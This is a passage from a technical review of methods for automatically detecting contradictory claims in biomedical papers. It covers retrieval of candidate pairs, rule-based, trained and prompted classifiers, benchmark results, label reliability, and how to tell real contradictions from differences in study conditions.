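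| Design | Supporting papers | Contradicting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embedding search with 25 negated versions of the query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embedding search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The negation filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 phrases such as "no evidence of", and a small language model then classifies those sentences. The filter seems to matter far more than the type of search. With it, embedding search found contradictions slightly better than keyword search did, and without it, both did badly. These results only partly support the conclusion of Sahoo and colleagues that embeddings lose negation and that keyword search is the better basis for finding contradictions. Searching with 25 negated queries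 also failed, but that failure is hard to interpret because the design ranked its results by a different formula, which Sahoo and colleagues think was probably at fault.

The filter also removes every contradiction that is worded positively, such as "raises" against "lowers", and these figures don't include that loss. If the original claim is negative, such as "drug X does not lower blood pressure", the filter removes the most direct contradiction, "drug X lowers blood pressure".

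On the competition's own task, which covers about 30 million documents, all the systems did poorly at finding contradictions. Llama-3-70B judged 23 runs (a run is one system's set of answers). The best F1 that Sahoo and colleagues list for contradicting papers is 15.67 out of 100, from a run that scored 53.41 for supporting papers. Their own system scored 8.57, the second-best result of any team. Its precision was 6.62%, so the judge rejected about 14 of every 15 papers that it offered as contradictions. Human assessors checked eight runs under stricter rules. The best had a precision of 8.33% and a recall of 10.00% for contradictions, and three found none, although one of those three hadn't looked for any.

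Mottin and colleagues tried to get round the problem by searching for the opposite claim. A language model split each sentence into simple claims and negated each one, so "sleep apnea can be prevented by losing weight" became "sleep apnea cannot be prevented by losing weight". The system then looked for papers that supported the negated version. The two runs that did this had F1 scores of 2.15 and 2.23 for contradictions. A simpler run, which used keyword search and an older NLI model, scored 4.21. The runs differed in several other ways, so the negated queries may not explain the lower scores. But if adding "not" barely changes a sentence's embedding, a search for the negated claim will return much the same papers as a search for the original.

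The models in these systems were small or old even in 2025. Current models would classify the retrieved papers far better, but they still couldn't classify a paper that the search didn't return.

### Finding conflicts in two whole texts

The TREC scores combine errors in searching with errors in judging. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, September 2026) separates the two. (This is a different Hossain from the lead author of *BioDivergence*.) The study gave language models two texts on the same subject and asked for all pairs of clauses that conflict, all pairs that agree, and everything that appears in only one text. The texts are news articles about the same event, political news and opinion pieces, and peer reviews of the same paper, so none is a research report.

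The collection has 22,558 pairs of texts, with 4,513 set aside for testing. To label them, two language models proposed conflicts and agreements, and three voted on each proposal. As a check, a person exhaustively labelled 100 pairs of texts by hand. The automatic labels matched the manual ones with an F1 of 93.59 for conflicts, lower than for the other categories. The texts average about 33 sentences each, so a pair of texts gives roughly 1,070 sentence pairs. On average, about two of those are conflicts, a base rate of 0.2%.

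Hossain and Karmaker tested 14 open models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. They also gave five of these models two easier versions of the task. In one, the model saw a single pair of clauses and had to decide whether they conflicted. In the other, it received all the clauses involved in conflicts and had to work out which conflicted with which. The table gives the F1 for conflicts, out of 100.

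| Model | Recognizing a conflict in a given pair | Matching supplied clauses | Finding conflicts in two whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 58.91 | 45.25 | 1.23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 55.75 | 59.00 | 7.54 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.07 | 46.52 | 18.53 |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.52 | 79.38 | 30.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.28 | 74.93 | 48.58 |

Phi-4-14B was almost as good as Gemma-4-31B at recognizing a conflict and better at matching clauses, but much worse on whole texts. A high score on supplied pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will find the pairs itself. The columns are not quite on the same scale, because a guess is often right on a yes/no question and almost never right in an open search. But guessing can't explain why two models that are nearly equal in the first column are 18 points apart in the last.

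On whole texts, about half of the conflicts Gemma-4-31B reported were wrong (48.90% precision), and it missed nearly half of the real ones (54.53% recall). It did better on agreements, with an F1 of 61.13, and better still on information that appeared in only one text, where it scored above 75. Across the three kinds of text, its score for conflicts ranged only from 47.48 on political texts to 49.72 on factual news.

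An analysis of 300 of its errors, drawn equally from the four things it had to extract, also suggests that searching is harder than judging. The model found the right two clauses but named the wrong relation in only 5.7% of the errors. It missed something entirely in 21.7% and linked the wrong clauses in 13.3%. Better judgment would have prevented another 21.7%, which were pairs on related topics that neither agreed nor conflicted in the required sense. A further 22.7% were mistakes in copying the exact wording, which would rarely matter in a contradiction check.

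Some of these scores are easy to improve. When Hossain and Karmaker told the models to reason step by step, the F1 of Qwen-3-32B for conflicts rose from 31.57 to 44.11, although Gemma-4-31B's fell slightly. Training helped small models even more. After training on the task, Qwen-3-8B reached 50.82, slightly above the best score of the much larger Gemma-4-31B, and it reached 47.85 with only a quarter of the training data. The training carried over only partly to new kinds of text. When the training data contained no peer reviews, the score on peer reviews was 4.79 points lower. Hossain and Karmaker tested none of the leading commercial models, and they switched off any built-in reasoning modes because in a pilot these produced very long output without better results. Current systems that reason at length may well do better.

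Hossain and Karmaker also measured how well similarity search finds the pairs. For each sentence in one text, they used a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to retrieve the most similar sentences in the other.

| | Nearest sentence is the right counterpart | Right counterpart is among the nearest five |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 63.49% | 92.48% |
| Conflicts | 37.04% | 79.97% |

This is the most direct evidence that similarity search is worse at finding opposites than at finding agreement, because both rows use the same texts and embedding model. The test was also easy, since each search covered only about 33 sentences. In a collection of thousands of papers, the right sentence would have to outrank many more others to reach the top five.

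These figures suggest that candidate selection raises precision but lowers recall. Pairing each sentence of one text with only the five nearest sentences in the other leaves about 165 of 1,070 pairs and keeps 80% of the conflicts, so the base rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.1%. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would then have a precision of about 9% instead of 2%, if its error rates stayed the same on these more similar pairs. But recall over the whole process would fall from 90% to 72% (0.80 × 0.90). With only the nearest sentence, recall would be 33%.

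### How much selection an AI-written report needs

None of these studies selected pairs from AI-written research reports, so what follows is inference. A report with 120 claims has 7,140 pairs, which a language model can compare at modest cost, so there is no need to select among them. Comparing every pair separately includes the conflicts that similarity search misses, and the model doesn't have to find them in one long prompt, which is difficult. But very few of the pairs will conflict, so there is a risk of many false alarms.

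Selecting pairs becomes necessary when one check covers many reports. Fifty reports with 120 claims each contain 6,000 claims and about 18 million pairs. Evaluation summaries are probably the easiest case, because most of their claims name a model and a test, and a program can group them by those names. Literature reviews are more like the biomedical papers, where the same question is worded in many different ways. For literature reviews, it would be safer to combine several methods, keep every pair that any of them selects, and retrieve at least five neighbours for each claim instead of one. The extra pairs take computing time and cause some false alarms, but a later step can reduce both.

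## Deciding whether two claims contradict

After selecting candidate pairs, a program uses a classifier to judge them. The classifier takes two claims and returns a label, such as "contradiction", "entailment" or "neutral", and usually a score. The user sets a threshold, and the program flags every pair whose contradiction score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more contradictions but raises more false alarms. Researchers have built such classifiers by writing rules by hand, training a model on labelled pairs, and prompting a general-purpose language model.

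### Rules for opposite relations

Rule-based methods compare subject-relation-object triples. *Towards medical knowmetrics* (Li, Peng and Du, 2021) uses SemRep to extract triples from lung cancer papers, and treats two triples as contradictory if they have the same subject and object but opposite relations. One group of ten relations includes CAUSES and STIMULATES, and the opposing group of ten includes PREVENTS, TREATS and INHIBITS. Negating a relation moves it to the other group, so "does not treat" is in the same group as CAUSES. Another 34 relations, such as "coexists with", are in neither group.

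The rule can catch contradictions even when neither claim contains a negation. In one pair from the PubMed task of Singhal and colleagues, one claim is that smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer, and the other is that smoking is associated with a higher risk of it. If SemRep turned these into "smoking PREVENTS kidney cancer" and "smoking CAUSES kidney cancer", the rule would flag them.

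But two groups are too few. "Drug X does not cause headaches" and "drug X does not treat headaches" fall into opposite groups, although both are true of any drug that has no effect on headaches. The rule also ignores dose and population, even though a painkiller can relieve headaches in most patients and cause them in people who take it too often.

Extraction errors make this worse, because a flag is reliable only if both triples are right. Li and colleagues cite precision figures for SemRep of 75% to 96%. If errors are independent, both triples in a pair would be right 56% to 92% of the time. That share is probably lower among flagged pairs, since a wrong triple is more likely than a correct one to clash with the rest of the literature. Rules may be more useful for collecting pairs that people then check. Lamichhane, Kahanda and colleagues (2023) used SemRep as the first step in building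 a corpus of contradictory sentences.

### A corpus built around yes/no questions

Much of the work on trained classifiers uses ManConCorpus, which Alamri and Stevenson built from 259 abstracts in 24 systematic reviews. Annotators label each claim once, according to whether it answers the review's question yes or no. This makes contradiction easy to define, because two claims contradict if they have different labels for the same question, and annotators never have to compare them directly.

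For example, if a review has ten claims, seven of them "yes" and three "no", ten judgments (one per claim) are enough to label all 45 pairs. Of these pairs, 21 (7 × 3) are contradictions and 24 are agreements.

The drawback is that a claim gets a "no" even if it neither affirms nor denies the answer, according to *An Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Model Performance* (Yazi, Vong and colleagues, 2021), which applied the same guidelines to another corpus. An inconclusive trial is therefore counted as contradicting every trial that found a benefit.

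*The Detection of Contradictory Claims in Biomedical Abstracts* (Alamri, 2016) combines rules with a trained classifier. One question in the corpus asks whether L-arginine reduces blood pressure in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Alamri's program extracts a triple from the question and one or more from each claim, then keeps the claim triple whose medical concepts are most closely related to the question's. It then looks up words in three lists: 16 negation terms, 345 verbs that mean "more" or "less", and 56 adjectives that mean "good" or "bad". For example, it codes "decreased" in one claim as "less" and marks "did not reduce" in another as negated. The classifier, a support vector machine, learns from these codes and the wording to answer yes or no.

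SemRep found triples in only a few of the claims, so Alamri switched to extractors designed for general text. The rule about opposite relations therefore has another weakness, since it can't compare claims that yield no triples.

### Training a model on labelled pairs

Most later classifiers build on BERT, a language model from Google. The program usually joins the two claims into one sequence, with a separator between them, so that the model can relate every word of one claim to every word of the other. A final layer produces a number z for each label, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

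**P(label) = e^z(label) / (sum of e^z over all labels)**

Suppose a model scores a pair of claims 2.0 for contradiction, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for entailment. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave the correct label. The penalty here is 0.24 if the pair is a contradiction and 1.74 if it is neutral. A probability of 0.786 doesn't mean that 78.6% of such pairs are contradictions, especially if contradictions are much rarer among the pairs the model is used on than they were in training.

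Another design encodes the two texts separately and then merges the results. Yazi and colleagues used it to compare claims in ManConCorpus with their questions. The best of five versions had an F1 of 0.922 for recognizing "yes" claims, but answering "yes" every time would score 0.82, because 180 of the 259 claims are "yes". The model was much weaker on the "no" claims, and every contradiction includes one. Its precision of 0.867 and recall of 0.987 for "yes" claims imply that it misclassified about 27 of the 79 "no" claims as "yes". A check based on these answers would miss roughly a third of the contradictory pairs.

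#### Claims about COVID-19 drugs

In *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature*, Sosa, Suresh and colleagues (2023) extracted claims from papers available by June 2020 and sampled 1,000 pairs that mentioned any of seven treatments. Nurses and a biomedical researcher labelled the pairs. Under the labelling rules, two claims contradict each other if they share at least one drug, express opposite views of it and have at least similar contexts. If one claim is definite and the other only expresses uncertainty, the pair is neutral.

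Many claims occurred in several pairs, so Sosa and colleagues dropped some pairs to keep any claim from appearing in both the training and the test data. This left 778 pairs. The test set contains 187 of them, including 21 contradictions (11%).

Only 434 pairs remained for training, so they trained the model on other datasets first, from the most general to the most specific. The order was MultiNLI (433,000 pairs of general text), MedNLI (14,000 pairs based on doctors' notes), about 2,800 pairs made from ManConCorpus, and finally the COVID-19 pairs. They used at most 500 pairs from each so that the largest dataset wouldn't dominate. The table gives the results for PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers.

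| Training | F1, averaged over the three labels | Recall for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| General to specific | 0.690 | 57.1% |
| Specific to general | 0.428 | 38.1% |
| Random orders (average of four) | 0.523 | 41.6% |
| General to specific, with only one claim of each pair visible | 0.485 | 19.0% |

The best recall was 12 of 21 contradictions, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 37% to 76%. The benefit of training on the datasets in order from general to specific is also uncertain. In a preliminary experiment on separate validation data, Sosa and colleagues got an F1 of 0.503 with that order, 0.474 with the reverse and 0.475 with all four datasets mixed. Adding the other datasets made a bigger difference, since training on the COVID-19 pairs alone gave an F1 of 0.311.

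They then used the best model on 5,336 pairs of claims about remdesivir or hydroxychloroquine, taken from 50 papers. It flagged 322 pairs, and they read those with the highest scores. One claim, from a trial with 233 patients, was that remdesivir did not significantly reduce the amount of virus in their airways. The model flagged claims from 19 papers as contradicting it. These included findings that the drug binds strongly to a viral enzyme, that it reduced lung damage in monkeys, and that it did better than placebo in a trial with 1,064 patients.

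For hydroxychloroquine, they started from a study that linked the drug to fewer deaths among critically ill patients. They found two trials through the flagged claims that did not support its use, one in people with mild to moderate illness and one on preventing infection.

These pairs are all context-dependent disagreements, and none is clearly a contradiction in the strict sense. The negative claim about remdesivir mentions the drug's strong effects in preclinical models, so it is consistent with the monkey study. The larger trial could also be right, because a drug may help patients recover without measurably reducing the virus in their airways. The hydroxychloroquine studies involved different groups of patients.

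The flags led quickly to relevant evidence, as intended, and Sosa and colleagues write that later research strongly supported their conclusions. But they did this exercise after the main results on both drugs were known, and they don't report what share of the 322 flags were correct.

#### Training pairs from a medical vocabulary

Expert labels are expensive, so Makhervaks and colleagues generated training pairs automatically from SNOMED, a structured vocabulary of more than 350,000 clinical terms. Under "cardiac output", for example, SNOMED lists one finding marked "increased" and another marked "decreased", and their program treats the two as contradictory. It also looks for terms with opposite wording, such as "shortened P wave" and "prolonged P wave". It then finds PubMed sentences that contain these terms and gives each pair of sentences the same label as the pair of terms.

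This can match unrelated sentences. For example, it paired a sentence about how fast pulse waves travel through tiny blood vessels with one about a patient with a slow pulse. To remove such matches, the program keeps only pairs whose sentences share enough words. When annotators checked 100 of the generated pairs, 82% of the labels were right.

Makhervaks and colleagues tested nine models on Cardio, a set of pairs they made from ManConCorpus. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contradictory pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-contradictory pair (0.5 is guessing). Adding the SNOMED pairs to the training data improved eight of the nine models. The best was BERT-Small, which rose from 0.858 to 0.958 although it has only 29 million parameters. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so users can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold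 they choose.

### Prompting a language model

A prompted model needs no labelled pairs for training. The prompt contains a definition of contradiction, the two claims, and an instruction to return a label or a rating. To count only contradictions between claims about the same dose and the same kind of patient, a developer can add that condition to the prompt, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels.

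*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes ContraCrow, a system that extracts claims from a paper and rates how strongly the rest of the literature contradicts each one. ContraCrow compares each claim with search results instead of with one other claim, but the rating works the same way. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.842. When the system flagged every claim rated 8 or higher, its accuracy was 73%, its precision 88% and its false-alarm rate 7%.

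These three figures imply that about half of the test cases were contradictions and that the system caught only about 53% of them. If only 1% of cases were contradictions and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 7%. A higher threshold might not help much, because people agreed with 70% of the flags rated 8 and 70% of those rated 9 or 10.

Newer models don't necessarily find more contradictions than older ones. *Contradiction recall ladder data*, an undated supplement that covers models as recent as GPT-5.5, reports how many of 23 known contradictions each method found. With a simple prompt, GLM-5.1 found five, GPT-5.5 four and a DeepSeek model three. A PubMedBERT model trained on MedNLI found two. With a more structured prompt, GLM-5.1 found three and the DeepSeek model one. A human reviewer found 13, but had the sources open and knew that the cases were contradictions.

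The differences between the models could easily be chance, as the 95% interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 10% to 42%. Some of the misses may also have occurred because the program cut off the evidence before the contradictory passage, not because the model misjudged it. *Contradiction Error Taxonomy and Truncation Confound Analysis* lists this as one type of error, and lists reading "no effect" as support for the claim as another.

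Current models probably do much better on short, complete pairs. Gemma-4-31B did in Hossain and Karmaker's test, although those pairs came from news, political texts and peer reviews. Neither test used ManConCorpus, Cardio or the COVID-19 pairs, so their scores can't be compared directly with the trained models' scores. Lan's experiment used cardiology claims, but the language model only added context, and a trained classifier made the decision.

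### Negation words and other shortcuts

A classifier can score well without comparing the two claims if some other feature of the test set predicts the answer. In the invented review with seven "yes" and three "no" claims, suppose that every "no" claim contains a negation and no "yes" claim does. A program that flags every pair containing a negation will flag 24 pairs, of which 21 are contradictions. Its recall is 100%, its precision 88% and its F1 0.93. The proportions are realistic, since about 30% of the claims in ManConCorpus are "no". But the program would wrongly flag two claims of no benefit, and it would miss the contradiction between "drug X lowers blood pressure" and "drug X raises blood pressure".

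Sosa and colleagues tested whether PubMedBERT relied on shortcuts by hiding one claim of each pair. A single claim isn't enough to tell whether a pair is contradictory, but the model still had an F1 of 0.485, compared with 0.23 for always answering "neutral". It may have learned that certain kinds of claims, such as negative ones, occur more often in contradictory pairs. However, it found only four of the 21 contradictions with one claim hidden, compared with 12 when it had both, so most of its success at finding contradictions depended on comparing the claims.

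Makhervaks and colleagues removed negation words from Cardio to make a version called Hard-Cardio. Without the SNOMED pairs, the AUC of BERT-Small fell from 0.858 on Cardio to 0.717 on Hard-Cardio, while that of a larger model, DeBERTa-Base, fell only from 0.861 to 0.845. With the SNOMED pairs, DeBERTa-Base reached 0.936 on Hard-Cardio.

These results are hard to interpret because removing a negation can change the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, one claim is that atorvastatin improves blood pressure control, and the other is that a statin "does not have an additional blood pressure lowering effect". Without "not", the two claims agree. If the labels stayed the same, a model that correctly classified such edited pairs would be marked wrong, and a high score would suggest that the model was using some other shortcut. A better test would reword the claims without changing their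 meaning, for example by replacing "did not lower blood pressure" with "left blood pressure unchanged".

### The 97% result for PubMedBERT

The most impressive score on ManConCorpus is hard to evaluate. In a one-paragraph abstract in *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, Kahanda (2025) reports that PubMedBERT classified pairs of sentences as contradictory or not with an F1 of 97%. Kahanda calls the results preliminary and does not say how the pairs were split between training and test, whether the same abstracts or questions appeared in both, or what share of the pairs were contradictions. The abstract of *Explainable automated inconsistency detection in biomedical and health literature* (Lamichhane, 2024), a master's thesis on what appears to be the same system, also omits these details. Kahanda chaired the thesis committee.

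How the pairs are split into training and test sets matters a great deal when they come from a small set of claims. In the invented review, each claim occurs in nine pairs. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to training, the chance that a claim in a test pair never occurs in training is about three in a million, because all eight of its other pairs would have to end up in the test set. Many answers then follow from the training labels alone. If claim A contradicts claim C, and claim B agrees with claim C, then A must contradict B. A model that has memorized which claims are on which side can label the test pairs without using the meaning of the claims.

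Keeping the abstracts separate prevents this kind of memorization, and the next section gives a measurement of how much overlap between articles matters. But two abstracts on the same question still share much of their vocabulary, so the strictest approach is to keep whole questions separate. Sosa and colleagues did this when they made their pairs from ManConCorpus. Yazi and colleagues balanced their ten test groups by label and mention no separation by question, so their model was probably tested on claims from reviews it had also seen in training.

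Makhervaks and colleagues don't explain how they split Cardio into training and test sets. Contradictions make up 42% of the training pairs but 24% of the test pairs. A random split would have put about 93 contradictions in the test set, which has only 55, so they probably kept some groups of pairs together, perhaps by question.

The share of contradictions can't explain the 97% by itself. A program that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 0.67 if half of Kahanda's pairs were contradictions, and 0.39 if 24% were. Overlap between the training and test data could explain much more. On the COVID-19 pairs, where no claim occurs in both training and test, PubMedBERT found only 57% of the contradictions, even though its training included ManConCorpus. The two tests also differ in subject and labelling, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of overlap. But the 57% is probably the better guide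 to how a model will do on questions it hasn't trained on.

Even if the 97% held up on new questions, precision would drop to about 25% at a base rate of 1%, assuming the score came from a balanced test with equal precision and recall.

### What a score on supplied pairs predicts

A score on supplied pairs fairly compares two classifiers on the kind of pairs in the test. It also gives a rough upper limit on a complete system's recall, since the system can't flag a contradiction that its classifier rejects. It doesn't measure how well a model finds the pairs itself, which was much harder for the models in Hossain and Karmaker's test.

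Precision can also be much lower on real papers. Makhervaks and colleagues sampled 850 abstracts, took the sentence in each that was most similar to the title, and compared that sentence with sentences from related articles. A BERT-Small model trained on the SNOMED pairs flagged 51 abstracts. The researchers removed those whose sentences reported no clinical outcome, and annotators judged nine of the remaining 24 to be real contradictions. Precision was therefore 38%, or 18% if the 27 removed flags count as errors.

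In 12 of the 15 false alarms, the two claims reported opposite outcomes but involved different treatments or study designs. Testing on Cardio could hardly have revealed this problem, because both claims in each Cardio pair answer the same question. BERT-Small's AUC of 0.958 on Cardio was therefore a poor guide to its performance on real abstracts.

The test sets are also too small to measure the low false-alarm rates that a useful check needs. Cardio's test set has 172 pairs that aren't contradictions. A program that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1.7% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs). At that false-alarm rate, with a recall of 90% and the older Hossain test set's base rate of 0.28%, precision would be 13%. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.25%, a program would have to get about 1,200 such pairs all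 right.

None of these classifiers was tested on AI-written research reports, so their accuracy there is unknown. ManConCorpus contains conflicting answers to medical questions, whereas a contradiction in an evaluation summary might be two different scores for the same model on the same test. For such summaries, a current language model with a precise prompt is probably a better starting point than a classifier trained on cardiology abstracts. To measure its false alarm rate, a developer would need to label pairs of claims from real reports, including many that differ only in the model version, test settings or date.

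## Separating real contradictions from differences in study conditions

When Makhervaks and colleagues ran their classifier on real abstracts, most of its false positives were pairs of studies that had opposite outcomes but used different treatments or designs. Such pairs are common because researchers rarely repeat a study exactly. They try a drug at another dose, in sicker patients or for longer, often to see whether the result changes.

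Claim extraction can drop the condition that differs between two studies. In an example from *Investigating the role of interleukin-1 beta and glutamate in inflammatory bowel disease*, high doses of interleukin-1 beta, a protein involved in inflammation, caused seizures only in mice that had the receptor for it. SemRep's triple, "Interleukin-1 beta CAUSES Seizures", leaves out the receptor condition.

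### Reading the flagged pairs by hand

*Towards a characterization of apparent contradictions in the biomedical literature* (Rosemblat, Fiszman and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to find out what causes such flags. The study used SemMedDB, a database of the triples that SemRep has extracted from PubMed. For 20 diseases, it retrieved triples with opposing relations, such as TREATS and CAUSES, which yielded 117,676 triples from 62,360 abstracts published between 1980 and 2016.

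They then removed hedged statements, overly general terms and extraction errors, first with automatic filters and then by reading. The filters left 2,236 candidate pairs. After reading these, Rosemblat and colleagues accepted only 58 (2.6%) as apparent contradictions, and they sorted the 58 into five categories:

- differences internal to the patient
- differences external to the patient
- whether a substance comes from inside or outside the body, such as a hormone that the body makes and the same hormone given as a drug
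- known controversies
- contradictions in the literature

Most of the 58 fell into the two patient categories, whose subcategories include species and dosage. Only the last two categories are for contradictions with no identified difference that could reconcile the claims, so unexplained contradictions made up fewer than half of the 58, or less than about 1.3% of the candidate pairs.

In their lung cancer study, Li and colleagues give a count for each explanation. They found 127 candidate pairs in 9,215 abstracts, mostly of trials and meta-analyses. After reading the pairs, they narrowed them to 25 groups of conflicting claims, 21 of them about drugs.

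| Explanation given | Groups (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Study design, such as different participants, doses, durations or sample sizes | 11 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 4 |
| Observational studies against randomized trials | 2 |
| Research settings against real-world settings | 2 |
| Short-term outcomes | 1 |
| Publication and citation bias | 1 |
| SemRep error (this group is also under study design) | 1 |

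Some of these explanations are weak. Cost-effectiveness is about whether a treatment is worth its price, so it can't explain why one paper finds that a drug works and another finds that it doesn't. For the cancer drug paclitaxel, Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to study design, but one of the two sentences they print states only that a study's purpose was to evaluate the drug. That sentence reports no finding that could conflict with the other.

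### Six conflict types and thirteen kinds of difference

Hossain and colleagues designed *BioDivergence* to test whether a program can tell why two claims differ. It contains 11,865 pairs of claims: 10,183 for training, 840 for development and 842 for testing. Each pair has a conflict type, a list of the relevant differences between the studies, the most important difference (if there is one) and a short explanation. The table shows the six conflict types, with counts from an older version of the dataset that has 12,500 pairs.

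| Conflict type | When it applies | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The claims are compatible or answer different questions | 8,249 |
| Contextual contradiction (context-dependent disagreement) | A concrete difference between the studies explains the conflict | 2,280 |
| Underspecified apparent contradiction | The claims seem to conflict, but key details are missing | 1,856 |
| Unresolved scientific controversy | Repeated studies support both sides | 88 |
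| Direct contradiction | The claims are incompatible under the same conditions | 26 |
| Evidence insufficiency | The evidence is too weak to judge | 1 |

Twelve of the thirteen kinds of difference are specific: patient population, geography, time period, laboratory method, study design, dose or treatment, disease subtype, strain of the organism, genetic background, clinical setting, source of the sample, and definition of the outcome. The thirteenth covers differences that probably exist but don't appear in the abstracts.

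Disease subtype is by far the most common difference between studies in *BioDivergence*, with 1,723 mentions in the older version, followed by strain (628) and population (580). Dose or treatment has only nine. In drug trials, *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale* (Lan, Menke and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in dose or duration in 35.6% of contradictory pairs. The frequencies in *BioDivergence* may therefore reflect its choice of papers and its labelling more than the usual causes of disagreement.

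Hossain and colleagues give the example of two claims about colistin, a last-resort antibiotic. Laboratories report a bacterium as susceptible if 2 mg/L of colistin or less stops it from growing, a cut-off called a breakpoint. One claim is that this breakpoint correctly identifies susceptible *Acinetobacter baumannii* in Greek intensive care units. The other is that it misclassifies 30% of colistin-resistant *A. baumannii* in a Thai surveillance study. Hossain and colleagues say a standard NLI system would label these claims contradictory, whereas a useful one would explain the difference by geography, bacterial strains and laboratory methods.

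But the two claims may not conflict, because one is about susceptible bacteria and the other is about resistant ones. A breakpoint can classify every susceptible sample correctly and still misclassify 30% of the resistant ones, even in the same hospital. If the claims did conflict, the difference in country would explain it only if the strains or laboratory methods also differed in a way that affects the test.

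### Results with and without shared articles

In the older version of *BioDivergence*, 93.6% of test pairs had at least one abstract that also appeared in training, and in 52.0% both did. For the current version, Hossain and colleagues linked all articles that share a pair and kept each linked group in one set, so no article appears in both training and test. They trained a model based on BiomedBERT (formerly PubMedBERT) on each version. F1 for context-dependent disagreements was 0.521 on the old test set and 0.401 on the new one.

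Hossain and colleagues attribute this 12-point drop to the shared articles, which a model can memorize, but their other results suggest that memorization explains little of it. The F1 of Mistral-7B, a general language model that they did not train on any of the pairs, fell almost as far, from 0.502 to 0.389, so the new test set seems to be harder even for a model with nothing to memorize.

F1 may be lower on the new test set partly because context-dependent disagreements are rarer there. They make up 27% of the old test set but only 18% of a sample from the new test and development sets, and F1 tends to fall as a class gets rarer. Keeping articles separate is still sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence that sharing articles across sets raised the older score by much.

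Models had more trouble naming the main difference. For the pairs in the old test set that have one, always guessing the most common difference would be right 55.2% of the time. The trained model was right 56.1% of the time and Mistral-7B 18.7%. The trained model reached 69.0% when Hossain and colleagues gave it the correct list of differences, so finding the differences accounts for much of the difficulty.

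In another test, they edited the old test pairs by changing the country, the date, the laboratory method, the patients or the outcome. The trained model changed its verdict on only 115 of 2,500 pairs, and these were the same pairs whichever detail they had changed. Its verdicts apparently depended very little on the study conditions.

### What the labels can support

All these scores measure agreement with labels that mostly came from Qwen2.5 7B, without full expert review. To test how much the labels depend on the model, Hossain and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, relabel a sample. The two models agreed on 643 of 998 pairs (64.4%).

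That figure is less impressive than it looks, because both models labelled most pairs "no conflict" and would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree if each assigned its labels to pairs at random, using each label as often as it actually did. Qwen labelled 697 of the 998 pairs "no conflict" and Llama 760, so by chance both would choose that label for 0.698 × 0.762, or 53.2%, of the pairs. The other labels bring chance agreement to 55.7%. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The models agreed on 64.4% of the pairs, which gives a kappa of (0.644 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557), or 0.20.

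Part of the disagreement arose because Llama received only the claims, whereas Qwen also received the abstracts. But Qwen's labels were not very consistent between runs either. When Hossain and colleagues reran it on 100 pairs, its new labels matched the released ones on 70 (kappa 0.46).

Rule-based labels may also have got into the new test set. Hossain and colleagues write that a language model produced all the labels in the test and development sets, but 119 of the 998 sampled pairs have the label "underspecified apparent contradiction". In the older version, only 17 of the 3,750 test and development pairs had that label, and most pairs with it came from a rule-based program used to fill up the training data.

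Labels like these can be used for rough comparisons, such as whether one model agrees with them much more often than another on the two common types, "no conflict" and context-dependent disagreement. Even in those comparisons, a newer Qwen model might have an advantage because it is related to the model that wrote the labels. The labels can't be used to estimate how often biomedical papers contradict each other. They also can't be used to test whether a program separates real contradictions from context-dependent disagreements, because the new test set contains no direct contradictions.

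### "Works" and "does not work" can be compatible

Sometimes two results need no explanation because they don't conflict. In an invented example, two trials of a drug for preventing heart attacks each report a risk ratio, the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group, so 0.80 means a 20% lower risk. The first trial reports a risk ratio of 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.97, and the second reports 0.88, with an interval of 0.70 to 1.11.

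The second interval includes 1, which means no effect, so by the usual convention the first result is significant and the second is not. The abstracts may therefore conclude that the drug "works" and "does not work". To find out whether the results conflict, a program has to compare them with each other, not with 1:

1. **Take the difference between the logarithms.** The intervals are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. ln 0.80 = −0.223 and ln 0.88 = −0.128, so the difference is 0.095.
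2. **Work out each standard error from its interval.** A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors wide. For the first trial, (ln 0.97 − ln 0.66) / 3.92 = 0.098. For the second, (ln 1.11 − ln 0.70) / 3.92 = 0.118.
3. **Combine the standard errors.** √(0.098² + 0.118²) = 0.153.
4. **Divide.** 0.095 / 0.153 = 0.62.

The results are about 0.6 standard errors apart. If the drug had the same effect in both trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. Pooling the trials gives a risk ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.96, so the trial that "found no effect" slightly strengthens the case for the drug.

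The data don't show a difference in the drug's effect between the two trials, but the effect could still differ considerably. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two risk ratios runs from 0.67 to 1.23.

The wording can mislead in the other direction too. The table compares the first trial with three possible second trials, all invented.

| Second trial | What the two abstracts conclude | Distance in standard errors |
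|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (0.70–1.11) | "Works" and "does not work" | 0.6 |
| 1.25 (1.02–1.53) | "Works" and "does harm" | 3.1 |
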